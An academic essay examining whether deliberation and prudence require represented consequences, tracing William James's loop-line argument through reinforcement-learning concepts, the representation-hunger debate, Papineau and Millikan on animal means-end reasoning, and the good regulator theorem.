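# Do deliberation and prudence require represented consequences? Reflex and planning in animals and machines

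## William James's argument and the terms it needs

Deliberation is comparing possible actions before taking one of them. Prudence is giving one's own later good or harm its due weight in a present choice. Both concern events that have not happened yet and may never happen, and it is an old puzzle how such events can affect what a creature does now. A common answer appeals to representation, meaning an inner state that stands for something that may be absent, and guides behaviour by doing so. On this view, someone who turns down a third drink has an inner state that stands for tomorrow's headache. Accounts differ on whether deliberation needs such states.

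Planning is usually contrasted with reflex. A reflex system responds to present input without predicting or comparing the consequences of its available actions. A planning system forms possible courses of action, predicts their consequences and acts on the comparison. Plenty of behaviour fits neither description neatly. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013), a review of a century of experiments on the subject, treats "reflective" and "reflexive" control as the two ends of what is probably a spectrum, and puts learned habits at the reflexive end.

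In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American philosopher and psychologist William James gave an early and unusually explicit argument about what separates reflex from planning. Starting with the example of frogs, he argued that the difference is a store of past experience, and that a creature without one can be neither deliberate nor prudent.

### The frog and the loop-line

Physiologists of the time studied the nervous system by cutting parts of it away and watching what the animal could still do. A frog whose brain has been removed, leaving only the spinal cord, lies flat and neither breathes nor swallows, but it will wipe acid off its skin with the correct foot for the spot. If the experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog waves the stump uselessly. Many frogs then pause and wipe the acid off with the opposite foot.

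A frog that has lost only its cerebral hemispheres, the paired upper part of the brain, looks almost normal. It steers by sight and jumps over obstacles or swerves round them. But according to James, it moves only when something present to its senses provokes it. It shows no hunger or fear, and it doesn't snap at a fly walking across its nose. James compared the experimenter to an organist who pulls out a stop and knows which tone will follow. An intact frog goes looking for food, changes its method to suit the prey, and tries one escape after another when held, and nobody can predict exactly what it will do next.

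From this James concluded that the lower centres act from "present sensational stimuli alone", while the hemispheres act from "perceptions and considerations". By a consideration he meant an expectation of what one will feel if one acts this way or that. His example was stepping aside from a rattlesnake. That prudent thought is made up of images of the snake's head moving, a sudden pain in the leg, swelling, chill, delirium, and the ruin of his hopes. He held that he had built all these images from things he had already felt or witnessed.

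He then drew the nervous system as an electrical circuit. A direct line runs from the sense organs through the lower centres to the muscles. The hemispheres add a longer path, the "loop-line", which current can take when it does not use the direct line. In his example, a tired walker on a hot day lies down on damp ground under a maple. The direct line alone would keep him there, but part of the current goes round the loop and wakes memories of rheumatism and catarrh, so he gets up and goes somewhere safer.

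The conclusion about prudence follows as a corollary. No animal without the loop-line, James wrote, can "deliberate, pause, postpone, nicely weigh one motive against another, or compare", and prudence is for it "an impossible virtue". He thought the cost showed in nature. Certain fish, thrown back into the water after being hooked, seize the hook again at once, and he supposed that only their enormous fertility kept them from extinction. James did not number his steps, but the argument seems to run like this:

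1. To deliberate is to weigh what one would feel after acting one way against what one would feel after acting another.
2. Those feelings lie in the future, so they can affect the choice only through something in the animal that stands for them.
3. Whatever stands for an absent sensation is a reproduction of sensations the animal has had before.
4. An animal without hemispheres keeps no traces to reproduce.

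So such an animal cannot deliberate or be prudent. Step 2 is the claim that consequences need to be represented. Step 3 is the separate claim that representations come only from the animal's own past. It could be false even if step 2 is true, because an animal born with a picture of what snakes do could represent those consequences without remembering them. Step 4 is an anatomical claim, and it is the one James came to trust least.

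### The child and the candle, link by link

James took his mechanism for the loop-line from the Austrian anatomist Theodor Meynert. A baby sees a candle flame for the first time, reaches for it by reflex, and burns its fingers. A second reflex pulls the hand back. One burn is usually enough to stop the baby from reaching for a flame again. If these two reflexes were its whole nervous system, the baby would reach for every flame it saw and pull back only when burned, for life.

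James's explanation rests on four assumptions. First, the same brain process gives the perception of a thing when a sense organ arouses it and the idea of that thing when another brain process arouses it. Second, processes that have once occurred together or in immediate succession tend to arouse one another later in the original order (the law of association). Third, excitement that reaches a lower centre tends to spread upwards and arouse an idea. Fourth, every idea tends in the end to produce a movement or to check one.

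On the first meeting, each event leaves a trace in the hemispheres. James labelled the traces s for sensation and m for movement, and the path connects them in the order s1, m1, s2, m2.

| Trace | First meeting with the flame | Second meeting |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | The child sees the flame | The child sees the flame |
| m1 | The arm reaches out | s1 arouses the idea of reaching, while the reflex starts the real reach |
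| s2 | The finger burns | m1 arouses the idea of the burn, with no burn yet |
| m2 | The hand pulls back | s2 arouses the idea of pulling back, and that idea sets off the movement |

The key step is in the last two rows. On the first occasion, the withdrawal had to wait for the pain. On the second, only s1 comes from the world. The rest of the chain occurs as ideas, faster than the arm can move, so the last link is "awakened in *idea* long before it can exist in *fact*". If the ideas are stronger than the direct reflex, the grasp stops halfway, which is what James meant by acting in anticipation.

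James's candle scheme explains how a stored sequence of ideas can keep a child from burning a finger, but it does not fully support his conclusion. The child runs through one course of action and one outcome, and these ideas either overpower the reflex or do not. The child does not compare two possible futures. To weigh one motive carefully against another, the hemispheres would have to run at least two such sequences and choose between them, and the scheme does not describe how they would do this.

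The same behaviour also has a simpler explanation. James summed up the hemispheres' work as "exchanges among the partners": the sight of the flame now triggers the movement that the burn originally triggered. He likened this to the switchboard at a telephone exchange. But once the sight of the flame is connected to withdrawal, the idea of pain that came between them may no longer have any effect. Dolan and Dayan recount that the telephone switchboard later became the favourite analogy of the stimulus-response theorists, who dominated psychology in the first half of the twentieth century and explained learning as a strengthening of the connection between a situation and a response. A child who pulls back might be foreseeing the burn or might only have learned such a connection, and we can't tell which from the movement alone.

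### James's own qualifications

James attached two reservations to the scheme. The first is that the loop-line is itself of the reflex type, because current runs in and then out again in the hemispheres as it does in the spinal cord. The paths in the lower centres are few and fixed, and those in the hemispheres are many and unstable, but he called this a difference "of degree and not of kind". So his argument does not oppose mechanism to something freer. In the vocabulary set out above, the burnt child's hemispheres would not count as a reflex system, because a prediction sits between the sight and the movement. That is compatible with James's broader use of the term, which would include them because the prediction is one more stretch of the circuit.

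James also thought the scheme probably makes the lower centres "too machine-like" and the hemispheres not machine-like enough. Later in the chapter he reported more careful experiments, in which some frogs without hemispheres moved about unprompted and ate flies, and he concluded that one could no longer hold strictly to Meynert's picture. He granted too that the hemispheres have instincts of their own, which involve no forethought when they first appear. He suggested that the candle story could be retold with every link inside the cortex.

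James did not withdraw the claim about prudence. His 1892 abridgment, *Psychology*, calls the hemispheres "the *chief* seat of memory" instead of "the seat of memory", and the difference between the two kinds of animal is now the "main" difference. But it repeats, word for word, the sentence calling prudence an impossible virtue. This is defensible, because the claim is about what an animal without a store of memories cannot do, and finding that some of the store lies lower in the brain than James first supposed does not affect it. The finding does make the claim harder to test by surgery, since an experimenter who removes the hemispheres can no longer assume that the store went with them.

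### What a store might hold

James spoke of "vestiges of past experience" but did not explain the phrase further. Later work, mostly in reinforcement learning (the mathematical study of how an agent can learn from reward which actions to choose), lets us be more exact. We first need a few definitions.

A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent receives, and its goal if it has one, to an action. A driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones is following a policy. Every agent that acts has a policy, so we can't infer how an agent arrives at its actions from the fact that it has one.

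A *world model* is information an agent could use to predict what follows each action in each situation. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the example of knowing that a left turn at a particular intersection leads to Cedar Street.

A *cached value* is a stored number that measures how well an action has turned out over time but doesn't record what the outcome was. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* gives the example of a commuter who stops at the same coffee shop every morning, probably out of habit. Years of decent coffee have given stopping there a high value. If the shop closes for maintenance, the value stays high, so the commuter needs something other than this value to work out that today's coffee will have to come from the kitchen.

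A small sum shows how far apart the last two are. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, an agent with a model might hold that action 1 in state 3 leads to state 4 with probability 0.4, and that arriving in state 4 brings a reward of 10. Suppose the other possibilities bring nothing and the episode ends there. The agent can then work out what the action is worth:

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

An agent with a cached value has only the 4. If both agents learn that state 4 has become worthless, the one that calculates the sum can redo it and get 0 before it moves. The one with the cached value keeps its 4 until it has taken the action and received nothing, perhaps many times. Dolan and Dayan describe cached values as "divorced from the outcomes that they predict", and *Putting desire on a budget* calls them "inscrutable", because the agent cannot examine how it got them.

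Caching is still attractive because looking up a number is quick, whereas searching a tree of possible actions and outcomes soon becomes unmanageable as the tree gets deeper. Dolan and Dayan describe caching as replacing computation with memory. That description is awkward for James, who contrasted the creature with memory to the creature of reflex. A habit is also a product of past experience, although it does not represent the past event or the future one.

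The remaining kind of store is the remembered episode. Lengyel and Dayan, in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), asked why anyone should act on the memory of a single occasion when statistics from many occasions ought to be better. Whenever their simulated "episodic controller" gets a larger reward than expected, it stores the exact sequence of situations and actions that led there. If it later encounters a situation from a stored sequence, it repeats the actions that followed. If several sequences apply, it follows the one that led to the largest reward.

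They compared this with a controller that learned a world model and searched it, adding noise to its estimates to represent the difficulty of searching. The episodic controller did better when experience was scarce, and its advantage lasted longer in environments where each action could lead to more places. With more experience it hardly improved, and the model-based controller overtook it. They set the amount of noise by hand and acknowledged that the choice was arbitrary, so the exact crossover point means little. The ordering is more believable, because repeating what worked is hard to beat after only one or two tries at something complicated.

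This controller is notable for James's argument because it never predicts anything. It stores a record of a past success and repeats the actions. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016), which built a learning system on the same idea, uses "model-free" in its title to distinguish it from planning with episodes, in which an agent would use its memories to work out what might happen. An agent can therefore use stored episodes with or without predicting consequences.

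James's examples require different kinds of stored knowledge. The burnt child needs to remember one episode in order and use it as a warning. Lengyel and Dayan's rule would not have kept that episode, because it saves only sequences that end well. The rattlesnake example requires more than one episode. Unless James had been bitten, no single memory of his contained the whole sequence from snake to delirium, so he must have assembled it from pieces. That is much closer to using a world model that can generate outcomes its user has never experienced.

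### What "present inputs alone" might rule out

The other half of James's formula is just as vague. Saying that an animal or machine acts from present inputs alone could mean that it keeps *no record of earlier moments* and receives only the current observation at each choice, which makes it a present-input agent. It could also mean that the agent has *no learned structure*, so nothing in its make-up reflects past experience, or that there is *no computation between input and action*, so the stimulus directly triggers the response.

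These can easily occur separately. A strong chess player shown a position from a game she has not seen has no record of the earlier moves, but she has decades of learning and may think for half an hour. A program that searches ahead using only the rules its programmer typed in computes a great deal without having learned anything. A practised typist has learned a great deal but seems to compute very little while typing.

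*Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* draws part of this distinction in a case where it matters in practice. Learning can adapt a bird's policy to its surroundings, but a bird that hides food must also remember where the food is, because the scene in front of it does not show this. When the present scene contains everything relevant, an agent can learn a great deal without this further memory.

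The absence of computation is another separate matter, since two agents could be looking at the same scene but evaluating their choices by different processes. Balkenius, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2020) write in *The Missing Link Between Memory and Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement-learning systems usually assume a function that immediately gives the value of any state or action, whereas people and animals gather evidence over time and sometimes have to imagine the future a choice would bring before they can evaluate it.

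James's frog, as he first described it, lacks all of these at once. It has no memory of a moment ago, no lessons from its past and no loop for the current to go round, so we can't tell from this example which absence makes prudence impossible. Engineers can separate them in an artificial agent by withholding every past observation from a network already trained on years of data. Such a present-input agent cannot look back on this morning's burn, but it may still have cached values or a world model built in beforehand.

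James asked whether a creature without a store can deliberate or be prudent. The answer depends partly on what counts as a store. If a cached value is enough, his requirement is weak, and almost anything that learns from reward will meet it. The requirement is strong if the store must be a model that generates outcomes, and it may then well be false for some of the abilities on his list. Pausing before a danger, comparing two actions, giving next year's harm its due weight, and changing course as soon as an outcome loses its value are different abilities, and there is no obvious reason why they should all need the same kind of store. The more precise question is whether each one requires remembered episodes, a world model, cached values, or no store at all.

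## Philosophical arguments for and against the requirement

Philosophers have used "deliberation" and "prudence" in different senses. The claim that deliberation requires represented consequences is nearly true by definition in some of these senses and false in others, so it helps to distinguish them first.

### What counts as deliberation

Aristotle distinguished prudence from deliberation. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he reports that people call some animals prudent because they show forethought about their own lives. But he says in the *History of Animals* that many animals can remember and learn while only humans deliberate, and in the *Physics* that spiders and ants work towards ends without inquiry or deliberation. He explains in *On the Soul* that anyone who deliberates has to measure the options against a single standard, which requires the ability to form one image out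 of several. On the popular usage he reports, an animal can be called prudent for what it does to secure its future, even if it compares nothing. James did not make this distinction when he denied both prudence and deliberation to any animal without hemispheres.

Thomas Hobbes required much less for deliberation. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* (1651), he describes it as an alternation of appetites and aversions, hopes and fears, about the same thing, which lasts until the creature does the thing or thinks it impossible. He says other animals have this alternation as much as humans do, so "beasts also deliberate". Suppose a hungry deer at the edge of a field steps towards the grass, steps back at a noise, then steps forward again. By Hobbes's standard it is deliberating, yet it need not represent being eaten. The grass could directly trigger an impulse to approach and the noise an impulse to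 retreat, with the stronger impulse determining what the deer does.

Hobbes probably thought that deliberators usually foresee something, since his full description of human deliberation includes good and evil consequences coming into our thoughts one after another. But when he extends deliberation to beasts, he relies only on the alternation of appetites and aversions, and the requirement doesn't follow from that. On prudence he is closer to James, since chapter 3 defines it as a presumption about the future drawn from past experience. He adds that some year-old animals pursue their own good more prudently than a child of ten.

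The American philosopher John Dewey describes deliberation as "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination)" of competing lines of action. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he says it begins when something blocks a habit. The person then tries out each course of action in thought to find out where it would lead, while the act can still be taken back. On this account, deliberation requires represented consequences almost by definition, because someone who rehearses an action must have something in mind that stands for the action and its results. This assumes that imagining is a form of representing, which some philosophers deny.

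James's claim about deliberation is therefore nearly trivial in Dewey's sense of the word and false in Hobbes's. The plainer meaning, comparing possible actions before taking one, lies between the two. A substantive argument for the requirement would have to start from this plainer meaning and show that comparing actions still requires representing their outcomes.

### The argument from absence

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio gave the best-known modern argument of this kind in *Doing Without Representing?* (1994). Rodney Brooks and other roboticists had built machines that coped with their surroundings without an inner model of them, and some philosophers had concluded that minds in general could do without representations. Clark and Toribio accepted what the roboticists had shown but rejected this conclusion about minds in general. They said the robots' problems were not "representation-hungry",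 because each robot could find a usable signal in its surroundings whenever it needed one.

Clark and Toribio called a problem representation-hungry if it concerns something absent or abstract. Absent things, such as tomorrow's coffee or an event that never happened, send the agent no signal it could use. Abstract categories, such as the pope's belongings, have members with no common physical feature; his ring and his robes look nothing alike. Deliberation and prudence mostly concern absent things. One example is a macaque that avoids fights with monkeys it has seen grooming a high-ranking female, who may come to their aid. The grooming is over and the fight hasn't happened, so neither can be steering the macaque now.

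Applied to James's question, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To deliberate or be prudent, an animal must act on account of outcomes that have not happened.
2. Only something present can affect what the animal does now.
3. The animal's surroundings do not carry enough information about those outcomes to guide it.
4. So something inside the animal must supply the information.
5. An inner state that does this stands in for the outcome, which makes it a representation of the outcome.

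So deliberation and prudence require represented outcomes. This is James's reasoning without his claim that every such representation must come from the animal's own past.

The numbered version is stronger than the claim Clark and Toribio made. They said only that such behaviour seems at first sight to need representations, and they allowed that someone might yet explain it without them. Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, emphasises this and reads them as issuing an empirical challenge to their opponents. But James called prudence without a store "impossible", and that claim needs the stronger version.

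Hobbes would reject premise 1 for deliberation, since his deer can act because of grass and noise alone. Nobody in the modern debate seems to reject premise 2. Participants instead dispute whether the surroundings lack the information and whether a useful inner state counts as a representation.

### Does absence turn an inner state into a representation?

Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, attack premise 5. Their example is a woman who has walked round a sideboard in her hallway for years. After someone removes it, she keeps walking the same curve, perhaps in the dark and without noticing. If she could walk round the sideboard without representing it while it stood there, removing it cannot have given her a representation of it, because the same process is running in both cases.

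One might object that the curve is now a mistake, whereas the interesting cases are those in which a creature copes well with absence. Degenaar and Myin anticipate this objection and discuss visual imagery, which by its nature concerns absent things. A popular theory holds that imagining something partly repeats seeing it. Many of the same brain areas are active, people who imagine an object covertly make the eye movements they would make when looking at it, and random eye movements disrupt the image. If seeing involves inner representations, imagining will involve them too. But some theorists think seeing is a skilled interaction with the world that involves no representations, and imagining could then partly repeat that interaction. Either way, Degenaar and Myin argue, the object's absence makes no difference to whether imagining involves representations.

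A defender of the requirement could stipulate that dealing with absent things is representing, and that any inner state which helps is therefore a representation. But then no discovery in neuroscience could count for or against the claim. The inner states also could no longer explain why the ability is representational, because they would count as representations only by contributing to an ability already defined that way.

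This seems right as far as it goes. Absence alone doesn't make an inner state a representation, so premise 5 needs repair. A defender can repair it by asking what the inner state is sensitive to. The woman in the hallway would walk the same curve whatever had happened to the sideboard, until she noticed or bumped into something. By contrast, someone choosing between two seaside towns can change her choice when she hears that one has flooded, before she has been to either. News about an absent outcome changes something in her, and her action changes to match. If the defender reserves the word "representation" for states that work like this, the claim is no longer a stipulation, because we can check whether a given creature has such states.

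Schlosser, another defender, thinks in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency* that Degenaar and Myin have explained too little. Mental imagery is only one way of dealing with what is absent, and he finds nothing in their account to indicate how hypothetical reasoning or deliberation about the future would work. He is also puzzled by the idea that imagery could repeat direct perception, since direct perception seems to require the perceived thing to be present. Degenaar and Myin do suggest that people might learn to think by using public words and then exercise the skill without any symbols, external or internal, but they offer this only as a possibility and don't develop it.

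Farid Zahnoun rejects premise 5 on other grounds. The fact that a person has tomorrow's headache in mind doesn't imply that some object inside her represents it. Zahnoun thinks the argument confuses the person's ability to deal with what is absent with whatever explains that ability. He suspects that the argument's appeal comes from an old assumption that like causes like. Facchin borrows Zahnoun's word "reified" for the notion of representation at issue, a concrete stand-in physically present in the system.

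A defender of the requirement can hold that consequences must be represented without claiming that each representation is a discrete object. If one party guest declines a drink because of the headache it would bring tomorrow, and another guest with the same drink has not thought of tomorrow, some present difference between them has to account for this. That difference need not resemble a headache, and it could be spread across half the brain. The defender therefore cannot assume that a neuroscientist could isolate it as a separate item, and a search for a store of consequences may not find anything that looks like a list of entries.

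### Is the information already in the surroundings?

Facchin disputes premise 3. He is an anti-representationalist, but he says repeatedly that he isn't arguing for that view here. He wants to show that the challenge to it fails at the outset, because it presupposes that an agent's surroundings generally lack the information it needs about absent things.

Facchin's main example is Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral, about 60 kilometres away. The cathedral sends her no signal, and she has no map of the city in her head. She finds it by following signs, reading station maps, checking her phone or asking someone. Facchin adds cases where people or animals put the information in their surroundings themselves. Expert bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make, and several species of wasp leave a chemical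 mark on places they have visited so that they don't have to remember them. He also cites some bacteria and yeasts, which prepare for a coming stress when they meet a cue that usually precedes it.

A natural objection is that Benedetta follows the signs to the metro and ignores those to the toilets, though no sign specifies which ones to follow. Facchin replies that this is a request for a positive account of how her mind works, which he never promised. That reply is fair in a dispute over the burden of proof, but it doesn't help much with James's question of whether a creature could deliberate without representing outcomes. The signs show Benedetta how to reach the cathedral, but they don't make her prefer the cathedral to the airport. They are also representations themselves, made by people who knew where the trains went, so someone still had to store what leads to what, even if it is now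 stored on a station wall.

One of Facchin's examples bears directly on artificial agents. In the 1980s, Gorman and Sejnowski trained small neural networks to tell undersea mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. One version had no hidden layer (no units between input and output) and still did well. Philosophers usually look for a network's representations in the activity of its hidden units, so Facchin concludes that this version had no representations and that the echo contained all the information needed.

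Training changed the network's connections, but Facchin argues that they do not represent what it learned. Philosophers tend to count a state as a representation if it tracks something, changing as that thing changes, or if its structure mirrors that thing. The connections stay fixed while the network runs, so they do not track anything. Each connection also helps the network recognise many things, and recognising each thing depends on many connections, so he finds that their structure does not neatly mirror those things either.

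Even if Facchin is right, the sonar network still owes its success to training, and he says that the surroundings are rich enough for "appropriately attuned" agents. Attunement is a vestige of past experience in James's broad sense. So someone who denies premise 3 must still accept that there is a store of past experience, and can dispute only whether it represents anything. The sonar network is also an odd example to use for prudence, because it sorts echoes that are present and never chooses an action for the sake of a later result.

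Facchin also argues that, even if premise 3 is true, the challenge has already been met. Representationalists themselves say that perception and movement often lack the information they need. A circular image on the retina could come from a small sphere nearby or a larger one further off, and signals from a moving limb reach the brain too late to steer the movement. By representationalists' own standards, then, seeing and reaching are representation-hungry. But Clark and Toribio conceded that simple robots see and move without representations, which would mean that some representation-hungry tasks don't require them.

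I don't think a defender of James has to accept this.

The concession covered simple robots, and it doesn't follow that people or frogs control their limbs in the same way. A delay of a fraction of a second is also much shorter than the months until next winter.

### Plans that outlast the deliberation

Schlosser thinks the debate has overlooked the clearest case for requiring representations. Suppose someone decides to go on holiday in April, somewhere with beautiful beaches. She finishes deliberating in an evening, but the decision has to guide what she does for months while she works out the place, dates and transport. Schlosser argues that such a decision would require representations even if thinking about absent things did not.

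Habit cannot explain it, because this may be her first holiday. A disposition triggered by a cue might explain a very simple intention, such as inviting a friend to dinner on next seeing her. But "somewhere with beaches in April" corresponds to no particular action, so she has nothing yet to be disposed to do. Schlosser claims that representations are the only plausible explanation available. He doesn't claim to have proved that a representation-free account is impossible, so a better explanation without representations would undermine his argument.

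He observes that a person who gets up early to catch a plane does not have to remind herself why she is travelling, which complicates James's picture. She retains a goal and some steps towards it, but the consequences that recommended the trip may no longer influence what she does. Represented outcomes could therefore matter when someone makes a plan but have no effect when she carries it out.

### Papineau's ladder

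David Papineau's work covers cases between reflex and full rehearsal. In *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning*, he illustrates human planning with a train of thought about a haircut. He needs one this morning, and the local barber will want to talk philosophy, but the one in Camden Town won't. The tube will be crowded but the day is fine, so he had better put on his walking shoes. Such reasoning requires general information of the form "behaviour B in condition C will produce outcome O", as well as facts about the present scene.

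Papineau, in *Human Minds*, asks which animals have such information and what they can do with it. He answers with a series of steps, each adding some flexibility to the ones before. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees*, notes that evolution branches and that it is tempting to picture it as a ladder, though he also asks whether a few important inventions might fall into a natural order. Papineau's steps are likewise best read as an order of abilities, not a ranking of species.

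| What the animal has | What this allows | What it still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Innate dispositions that work together with drives | Doing what brought its ancestors food or safety | Put two such dispositions together |
| Learning from reward | Doing what brought it food or safety before | Put two such dispositions together |
| Association between events | Using an old action in a new situation, as when a dog approaches at the sound of a bell | Use an action for an outcome that has never followed it |
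| Acquired desires | Using an old action for a new end | Learn from another animal's success |
| Learning by observation | Copying an action that it saw bring another animal food | Combine causal facts without limit, which Papineau connects with language |

Papineau thinks even the animals in the top row represent consequences. A fish feeds only when it is hungry. The function of its hunger is to get it food, and its inborn disposition to feed in a certain way fulfils its own function only if that behaviour produces food. So, he argues, the disposition represents that the behaviour produces food. This argument applies teleosemantics, a general theory on which a state's content depends on its biological function. He answers the objection that a disposition is nothing like a sentence by arguing that the disposition has some physical basis in the animal and combines with a drive and a perception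 to yield the right action, much as a premise would.

The fish has no way to join one such fact to another. Papineau imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when hungry and throws apples at predators when threatened. If a predator appears when there are no apples on the ground, the primate has all the information it needs, but it will not shake the tree, because only hunger triggers shaking.

Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for dry food and pull a chain for sugar solution. When the rats later became thirsty, they did not at first favour the chain. After drinking the solution while thirsty in a different place, they favoured the chain when they returned, although pulling it had never quenched their thirst. Dickinson took this as evidence that rats reason with something like sentences: the chain brings sugar solution, sugar solution quenches thirst,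 so pull the chain. Papineau agrees that the rats draw this inference but thinks two linked dispositions are enough for it. On his account, training gives the rats a desire for the solution and a disposition to pull the chain when they have that desire. Drinking the solution while thirsty then gives them a disposition to desire it when they are thirsty.

Papineau had hoped to find a step that only humans have taken. In an earlier paper, *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition* (2001), he proposed that animals use only means that they or their ancestors have used before, whereas humans can learn a new one by watching. Akins and Zentall, however, found that Japanese quail copied another bird's pecking or stepping on a treadle only if they had also seen it get food for doing so. Papineau accepts that the quail are a counterexample, though he suggests mechanisms for their behavior that involve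 no sophisticated reasoning.

His view makes James's requirement very easy to meet. If an inborn feeding disposition represents its consequence, then the fish represents consequences even though it is a reflex system that never predicts or compares anything. Representation would no longer distinguish reflex from planning. The ability to combine facts is a better candidate. The primate and the rat both have two useful facts, but only the rat can use them together.

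### Nut, dock and coconut

Ruth Millikan describes a kind of representation that requires even less of an animal. She calls it "pushmi-pullyu", after the two-headed beast in the Doctor Dolittle stories, because it describes a situation and directs behaviour at once. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means both that there is food here and that they should come and eat it. Camp and Shupe (2017), in *Instrumental Reasoning in Nonhuman Animals*, give "food-to-eat" and "predator-to-avoid" as examples of such states in simpler creatures. Schlosser mentions a proposal by Clark that such states also guide people's smooth, practised movements.

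An animal whose only states combine a fact with an instruction cannot separate the two. It can't keep "there is a predator" while dropping "run", so it can't use the fact to work out when the predator will leave. Its "food-to-eat" state also doesn't represent what happens after eating. Millikan's cases show how an animal can represent its situation, and act well on that representation, without representing the consequences of acting. The argument from absence tends to merge these two kinds of representation.

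Camp and Shupe are interested in animals that seem to do more. Researchers found a rhesus monkey, known as 84J, in a troop of about 1,000 that could open the local coconuts. It carried them to a concrete dock, the hardest flat surface on the island, and tossed them in a particular way. Camp and Shupe compare this with human problems such as opening a box or buying a house. Carrying a coconut to the dock gets the monkey no food until it throws the coconut, so something has to connect the trip with the later meal.

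That something could be a prediction, but it might also be one of Papineau's acquired desires. A monkey that once cracked a coconut on the dock by luck could come to want to be on the dock with a coconut, as a rat comes to want sugar solution. Once 84J had mastered the skill, it would look the same in either case, so the monkey's behavior the first time would be more informative.

In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley argues that animals can have reasons of their own without having concepts of them. Her criterion is flexibility, which an animal shows when one means fails and it tries another for the same end. James's intact frog, which tried one escape after another when held, would meet this criterion. But this kind of persistence requires only a lasting goal and some way of registering failure. The frog need not predict what any attempt will bring before making it, so Hurley's animals could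 be well beyond reflex without planning.

### A winter the animal has never seen

A squirrel born in spring buries nuts in its first autumn, before it has ever been through a winter. It doesn't need to have learned the technique from other squirrels. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels alone, on liquid food and with nothing to dig in. When he later gave them nuts, they went through the motions of burying them on a bare floor.

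This squirrel is prudent in the popular usage that Aristotle reports. It deliberates in Hobbes's sense if it wavers between eating a nut and burying it, whether or not it thinks of winter. It deliberates in Dewey's sense only if it imagines what would happen without a store. We can't quite rule that out, since it might piece together a winter from cold nights and empty stomachs, as James pieced together his snakebite. But a squirrel that tries to bury a nut in a hard floor doesn't seem to be picturing the result.

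The squirrel is a weaker example for the argument from absence than it first appears, because premise 1 may fail. The winter it prepares for is absent, since the animal has never known one, but winter may play no part in guiding its behaviour. Earlier squirrels that buried nuts survived more often, and this one inherited the tendency. Degenaar and Myin could compare the scratching on the bare floor to the curve round the missing sideboard, and Facchin could add that ripe nuts and shortening days already carry information about the coming cold. The defender should concede all of this and say that the squirrel isn't deliberating. That saves the requirement, but it means admitting that preparing for the future is poor evidence of foresight.

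Papineau would describe the same squirrel as representing that burying nuts in autumn produces food in winter. On his view the information came from its ancestors' winters, so James was wrong to insist that representations derive from the creature's own past. But the squirrel could do very little with this information. An inborn disposition of this kind wouldn't let it conclude that it should start burying nuts before a drought. On the most natural reading of Millikan's account, the squirrel has only a state like "nut-to-bury", which doesn't represent winter at all. Camp and Shupe's comparison with human problem-solving would be apt only if the squirrel went beyond the standard routine, for instance by finding another way to keep its nuts when the ground was frozen.

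It is harder to say whether the squirrel is prudent in a stricter sense. It gives up food now for food later, so its future good gets some weight. But natural selection set that weight, and the squirrel cannot revise it when winters turn mild. If prudence means only giving one's later good about as much weight as it should have, an animal can inherit it in a stable environment, and James was wrong to call it impossible without a store of memories. If prudence means adjusting to one's prospects as they change, the squirrel doesn't have it, and having it seems to require some way of registering those prospects.

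### What argument alone can settle

Philosophical argument settles whether represented consequences are required when the answer follows from the meaning of a word. Dewey describes deliberation as rehearsal in imagination, so no animal could be a counterexample, because an animal that did not represent outcomes would not count as having rehearsed anything. Very little experimental evidence is needed to show that an animal can also provide for a future it has never experienced, as the squirrel does.

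For comparison in the plainer sense, we can argue that if a creature changes its choice after receiving information about an outcome it has not yet encountered, while its surroundings stay the same, then something inside it carries information about that outcome. Whether a particular creature does this has to be tested by experiment. Even a positive result needs careful interpretation, because Dickinson's rats changed their choice and Papineau could still explain it with two dispositions and no explicit prediction. His explanation depends on the rats having tasted the solution while thirsty, so an animal that switched without such tasting would be much harder for him to explain.

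## Mathematical proofs that capable agents encode a model

Some engineers and computer scientists have tried to replace the philosophers' argument from absence with a proof. They try to show that any system that does certain things well enough, such as keeping something steady or reaching goals, must contain a model of its surroundings. Such a proof would apply to both frogs and software. Its relevance to James's claim depends on how "model" is defined and how much skill the proof assumes.

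### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt at such a proof comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to show that anyone who designs a regulator has to model the thing it regulates. As a corollary, they claimed that the living brain, so far as it keeps its owner alive successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

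In their set-up, a regulator responds to the states of a system, and the response and the state together produce an outcome. Regulation succeeds when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread. The theorem states that the simplest regulator that achieves this gives one definite response to each state of the system.

The proof first shows that if the best regulator responds to the same state in different ways, those responses must all lead to the same outcome. Otherwise, shifting some probability towards a response with a more common outcome would make the outcomes less spread out and so improve the regulator. The regulator can therefore drop all but one of the responses. That leaves a rule that gives one response for each state, which Conant and Ashby called a model of the system.

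In this report's terms, the rule is just a policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that a policy can give the same action in every state. Suppose a shut sluice gate keeps a pond at one level whether the river is low or in flood. The simplest perfect keeper always leaves the gate shut. Conant and Ashby's definition counts this policy as a model of the river, although nobody could learn from it whether the river was in flood. Their definition of success is also odd, since a pond that is always empty would count as perfectly regulated because its level never varies.

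Conant and Ashby themselves admitted that some regulators may succeed equally well without being models, and that the theorem shows only that these are "unnecessarily complex". Their paper's title is much better known than this qualification. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper on machine consciousness, still accepts that effective regulation requires an internal model and disputes only whether such a model would make a machine conscious. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), however, describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

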